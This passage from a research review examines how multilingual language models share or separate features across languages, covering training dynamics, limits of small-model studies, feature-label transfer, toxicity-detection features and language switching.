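Many early features belonged to one language, and those that spanned several languages often responded to punctuation. Features that respond to more complex grammar in several languages became important later. The researchers describe this as single-language features merging into shared ones. In the measurements, some features faded as others grew, which fits that description but doesn't prove that one turned into the other.

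The researchers compared the ten most important features for each language. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion, although accuracy had barely changed since 55 billion. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the other languages, and most of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation and brackets. Both languages have more complex agreement rules, so they may need some features of their own.

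The late increase resembles the pattern in the small BERT models, and the attention heads that handle agreement in a larger BLOOM model also became more similar across languages during training. But longer training doesn't always help. In the invented-language experiments, models that ended up with separate representations had split the languages early in training, and training for ten times as long didn't improve transfer. The sentence patterns in those languages consisted of random words, so the languages shared little structure apart from the facts themselves.

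Training can also increase specialisation. In all four English-Finnish models, the number of neurons that favoured one language fell quickly at first and then rose until the end of training. The rise was mostly in the first and last few layers, while the middle layers stayed strongly aligned between the two languages. A larger model that trains for longer could likewise gain both shared and language-specific features.

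## What studies of small models miss

Suppose researchers examine a model with a billion parameters, find that most of its features belong to one language, and conclude that language models keep their languages apart. The conclusion could be wrong even if they measured the small model correctly. There are three possible reasons why they didn't find a shared feature for a given concept:

- Absent: the small model has no common feature for the concept.
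- Weak: the model has one, but it fires less reliably or has less effect in some languages.
- Missed: the model has a shared feature and uses it, but the dictionary, the texts or the selection rule kept the researchers from finding it.

A feature that is absent from a small model may appear in a larger one, and a weak feature may become stronger. If researchers missed a feature that the small model has, their conclusion is wrong even for that model, and correcting the measurement could make small and large models look more alike.

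### Absent, weak or missed

A model is most likely to lack shared features when it has barely learned one of the languages. For example, the smallest Gemma 3 model represented Serbian sentences in much the same way regardless of what they were about, so it had few Serbian concepts to share with English.

Shared features can also be absent because a model hasn't trained for long enough. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each of six stages in the training of a Japanese-English model with 1.8 billion parameters. For each feature, they collected up to 50 of the texts that activated it most. They called the feature English or Japanese if at least 90 percent of those texts were in that language, and mixed otherwise.

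After 100 training steps, most features were mixed, but they fired on seemingly random fragments. By 10,000 steps, more features belonged to one language, such as one for the English word "known". By the end of training, at about 988,000 steps, mixed features had become more common again, and many now had a recognisable meaning in both languages. One, for example, fired where a text defined a term.

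A researcher who examined only the 10,000-step version would have seen a model more tied to individual languages than the finished one, even though both had the same number of parameters. Someone who counted mixed features without checking what they represented would have found a lot of sharing early in training, before the model had learned much of either language.

Harrasse and colleagues' features for men and women are examples of weak features. They didn't fire on the Arabic prompt, but the model seemed able to use them once the researchers added them. Someone who only recorded which features were active would have concluded that the model had no usable features for men and women in Arabic.

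Researchers can miss shared features because of how they select features. Andrylie and colleagues counted 503 shared features in Llama 3.2 1B, but they excluded any feature that didn't fire in nearly every text.

A dictionary trained only on English can also distort the result. *Multilingual Steering by Design* compared two sets of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia text spread evenly over 21 languages. The researchers used each set to steer the models' output into a chosen language. The multilingual dictionaries gave better control over the language and better translations with Gemma, but the gains with Llama were smaller.

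English dictionaries don't always make languages look more separate, though. The same researchers calculated a direction for each language by subtracting the average activity on text in other languages from the average on text in that language. They then measured how distinct these directions were:

$$s_\ell = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the language directions at layer $\ell$, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest. $s_\ell$ would be 0 if all the directions were perfectly correlated, and about 0.95 if there were 21 uncorrelated directions.

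In Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, this score was lower at every layer than in the model's own activations. The dictionaries had apparently lost information that distinguishes the languages, so a researcher using them could overestimate how much the languages share. The likely causes are English-heavy training text and the dictionaries' design, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

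### What small and mid-sized models already get right

Researchers don't need a very large model to find shared features. BLOOM-1B has one that responds to words for a boss in five languages. The most detailed evidence comes from two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features that represent number, gender, tense and other grammatical concepts in 23 languages:

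1. For each concept and language, they trained a probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to recognise the concept from the model's middle-layer activations.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature influenced each probe.
3. They kept the 32 most influential features for each concept and language, then calculated the overlap between languages.

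For some concepts, the overlap between languages reached about 50 percent, which means that two sets of 32 features had about 21 in common. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. General-purpose features can't explain most of the overlap between languages, because the multilingual features for two different concepts overlapped by only 14 percent on average.

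Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features from Llama 3 to see how much the probes depended on them. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61 percent, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64 percent, so the probes depended mostly on this smaller group.

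A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to alter the tense, number or gender of the translation, and rarely affected other grammatical properties. But for some concepts one feature was often not enough, and some attempts produced nonsense. The researchers also had to adjust how strongly they changed features for particular concepts and languages.

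Overlap was similar in the two models for most concepts, even though Llama 3 was trained mainly on English and Aya was designed for 23 languages. The sparse autoencoders were also trained mostly on English text, so this kind of training doesn't necessarily make a dictionary miss shared grammar. It could even exaggerate the sharing. If the dictionary has no features for what is specific to Hindi gender, the most influential features for Hindi must be ones that also fire on English.

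The study shows that shared grammatical features don't require a very large model. It doesn't compare models of different sizes, so it doesn't show whether the overlap would be higher than 50 percent in a model ten times as large.

### Whether feature labels hold in other languages

A dictionary has too many features to label by hand, so researchers usually use a language model. They give the model the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and it generates a short description, such as "diseases and conditions". If most of those texts are in English, the label may not predict what the feature does in other languages.

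Karne's test on Gemma 3 27B shows that this can happen. Karne used features that fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, took their labels from Neuronpedia, and discarded those whose labels described form, such as punctuation or script. Native speakers corrected paraphrases that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

The gap between English and Serbian grew with depth. At layer 16, the miss rate (the proportion of cases in which a feature doesn't fire) was 15 percent for English paraphrases and 21 percent for Serbian sentences. By layer 53, it was 7 percent for English and 30 percent for Serbian. The two Serbian scripts had almost the same miss rate at layer 16, but by layer 53 the rate was 26 percent for Latin and 35 percent for Cyrillic. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian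 and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

The features still tracked content in Serbian. At layer 53, they failed to fire on about 95 percent of unrelated sentences, so a miss rate of 30 percent is far from chance. The comparison also favours English and Russian, because Karne used those languages to select the features. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, since neither was used in the selection.

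Karne's hand check showed that some misses come from labels that are too narrow. But 92 percent of the checked labels at least partly fitted the texts that activated the feature most, so reading those texts isn't enough to tell whether a label is too narrow.

Karne repeated the test on two smaller Gemma 3 models. The table shows the miss rate for Serbian, averaged over the two scripts, at roughly matching depths. All the rates are based on labels from Google's Gemini.

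| Depth in the network | 1B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 14% | 23% | 20% |
| About half | 36% | 20% | 22% |
| About two-thirds | 37% | 26% | 22% |
| Near the end | 54% | 33% | 26% |

Near the end of the network, the features miss Serbian about half as often in the 27B model as in the 1B model. The miss rate for English paraphrases is between 6 and 10 percent at all three sizes, so the larger models aren't more reliable in every language. This looks like a case of weak features, since the 1B model has features that work in English and Russian but often fail in Serbian.

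The effect of size depends on the layer. A quarter of the way through the layers, the 1B model has the lowest miss rate. The difference between the 12B and 27B models is too small to support strong conclusions. The late-layer miss rate was 8 to 9 points higher for Cyrillic in all three models, so greater size did not close the gap between the scripts.

Karne doesn't claim a trend with size. The test selects different features in each model, so differences in miss rate between models may partly reflect which features were selected. A related feature may also fire in place of the missing one, in which case the model has not lost the content.

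The safest way to use feature labels is to test them in each language that matters. Karne also suggests using examples from several languages to label features, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to translations.

### Finding toxic text in other languages

The same problem is more serious for a monitor that detects harmful content. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, tested whether features that detect toxic text in English also work in 12 other languages. The tests used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, with 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples per language to find the features and another 1,000 examples to test them.

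They scored each feature by how much more often it fires on toxic text:

$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

They then selected a few of the highest-scoring features in a layer and classified a text as toxic if any of them fired anywhere in the text. For English, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 in both models. F1 combines the proportion of toxic texts a detector catches with the proportion of texts it flags that are toxic. Half the test examples were toxic, so labeling every example toxic would score 0.67.

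The team measured sharing by finding the ten best features separately in each language and calculating their overlap. The overlap was highest between closely related languages, especially European ones, and lowest between distant ones. It peaked in the middle layers of both models and was somewhat higher and steadier in the 8B model.

This measure can understate how useful a feature is across languages. A feature that ranks fifth in English and twelfth in Arabic doesn't count as shared, even though it may detect toxic text in both. Testing the English features directly on other languages avoids this problem. They worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The 8B model again did better and more consistently.

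The 8B model's dictionary was twice as wide as the 1.7B model's. Wider dictionaries lowered overlap in Karne's measurements, so the extra width probably doesn't explain the improvement. But a wider dictionary might contain more precise toxicity features, which could help transfer. The 8B model also has more layers, and the comparison covers only two models.

Someone who tested an English-based monitor on the 1.7B model would probably underestimate how well the same method works on the 8B model, but relying on English features in Amharic would be a mistake at either size.

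Finding features separately in each language needs little labelled text. With a tenth of the original data, the classifiers kept about 99 percent of their performance, so a few hundred labelled examples per language may be enough. Combining features from several layers often helped in languages where no single layer worked well.

### The opposite error

Researchers who know the limits of small models can wrongly credit size for anything they find in a large one. Templeton and colleagues found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet but didn't examine a matched smaller model, so their finding isn't evidence of a size effect. Llama 3 8B has a gender feature that spans 15 languages, which researchers might have attributed to scale if they had first found such a feature in a frontier model.

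Language-specific features can still matter once a model shares many concepts across languages. *Qwen-Scope* examined a fault in which a model answering in one language suddenly switches to another. In five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, a feature for Chinese became gradually more active in the tokens before an unwanted switch to Chinese. Subtracting this feature's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting a feature for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

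During fine-tuning, the team then penalized the model for activating features of the unwanted language. The table shows how often responses contained unwanted text in each language.

| Unwanted language | 1.7B, standard training | 1.7B, with penalty | 8B, standard training | 8B, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.81% | 0.22% | 0.96% | 0.66% |
| Russian | 0.19% | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.07% |
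| Korean | 0.36% | 0.00% | 0.43% | 0.07% |

After standard training, the 8B model switched languages about as often as the 1.7B model. The penalty helped at both sizes, though less at 8B. A model can represent the meaning of an answer in shared features and still depend on language-specific features to write it in the right language. Findings from small models about these language-specific features may therefore apply to larger models better than findings about how much meaning the languages share.

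### An example with a 1B model

Suppose a researcher studies a model with 1 billion parameters, using public feature dictionaries trained mainly on English. She runs the model on separate collections of English, French and Korean web text. Of 1,000 features that fire regularly, 800 fire mainly in one language. Several checks would help her decide whether to expect the same in larger models.

A researcher who counts few shared features across languages should first check whether her texts cover the same content. Korean web pages mention Seoul more often than French ones do, so a feature for Seoul could look specific to Korean even if it responds to the city in every language. Using translations of the same sentences removes this difference. If the overlap between English and Korean is 0.25 for translations and 0.08 for unrelated sentences, the model shares a good deal of content between the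 two languages, and her original count was misleading. If the scores are 0.10 and 0.08, she has found little sharing so far.

Next, she can check how well the dictionary reconstructs the model's activations in each language. *Language Defaults Before Content* uses the score

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Changing features can't affect whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so this score limits what she can conclude from them. If fidelity is 0.8 for English and 0.5 for Korean, the error in Korean is half as long as the activation itself and could contain shared features.

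She could then train a new dictionary on equal amounts of the three languages and compare the activations directly using cosine similarity. If both methods show more sharing than she first found, she missed features, and her finding doesn't hold even for the 1B model. If both still show little sharing, the dictionary probably isn't the cause.

The low overlap between English and Korean may also reflect the model's poor Korean. To check, she can ask it the same questions in English, French and Korean, and repeat the measurement on those it answers correctly in all three. If the overlap between English and Korean is now close to that between English and French, the model's poor Korean mostly explains the original result. Larger models usually know more Korean, so she should then expect them to share more features between English and Korean. If the overlap stays low, her finding is more likely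 to extend to larger models.

To look for weak shared features, a researcher can take a feature for smallness found in English and add it to a Korean prompt about something else, using an unrelated feature as a control. If only the smallness feature changes the answer as expected, later layers can use it in Korean even though it doesn't normally activate there. A larger model may activate it more reliably. If the answer doesn't change, the researcher should try adding a feature found in Korean to an English prompt before concluding that the model has no shared feature.

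If the developers released checkpoints from earlier in training, a researcher can measure how sharing changed as the model trained. Overlap that was still rising at the end would suggest that longer training alone could raise it further, while overlap that had levelled off long before then would make short training a less likely explanation for a low result.

None of these checks replaces measuring larger models. She could use the 4B, 12B and 27B models from the same family, with the same sentences, matching depths and several dictionary widths. The results could take several forms:

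- Sharing stays low at every size: her finding extends within this family, and she should test a second family before generalising further.
- Sharing rises up to 4B and then levels off: the finding applies to very small models, and a 4B model is a reasonable substitute for a 27B one.
- Sharing keeps rising up to 27B: she shouldn't apply the 1B result to larger models or assume that the rise stops at 27B.
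- The trend reverses when she changes the dictionary width: she can't yet draw a conclusion about size.

She should also check which layers contain the 800 language-specific features. If nearly all are in the last few layers, a similar pattern is likely in many larger models, because they also have to output words in a particular language. If most are in the middle layers, where other studies usually find the most sharing, the result is more surprising and she has more reason to test it at other sizes.
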